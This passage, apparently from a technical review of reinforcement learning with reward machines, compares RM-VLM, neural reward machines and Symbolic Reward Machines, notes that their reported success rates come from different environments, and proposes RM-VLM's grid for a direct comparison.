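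RM-VLM is the better choice when the environment gives no reward, because it computes its own, while a neural reward machine would have nothing to learn from. RM-VLM is also better when objects look familiar and an untrained agent rarely succeeds, since it can label a pickaxe without first completing a task. If the observation is a short list of meaningful numbers and the rewards are reliable, a Symbolic Reward Machine is easier to check than either of the other two.

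Reward-trained grounding has an advantage when the environment gives reliable rewards but the symbols are hard to describe or recognise. For example, a partly open window didn't count as open, but the vision-language model could not reliably tell it from a fully open one. If the environment gave a reward only for a fully open window, a grounder could learn the boundary from that reward. The same applies to unusual sensors whose readings a vision-language model has never seen. These advantages follow from how the methods work, but the experiments above do not test them.

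None of these studies tests neural reward machines against Symbolic Reward Machines, RM-VLM or GRAIL. Their success rates also come from different environments. For instance, RM-VLM's grid uses ten fixed layouts, while the grid in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* changes in every episode.

RM-VLM's grid would suit a direct comparison of the two methods. The agent can stand on one of six objects or on an empty cell, so a neural reward machine would need only seven symbols. The expert-written machines could supply its rewards, and the existing true labels could be used to measure how well each method recognises the objects.
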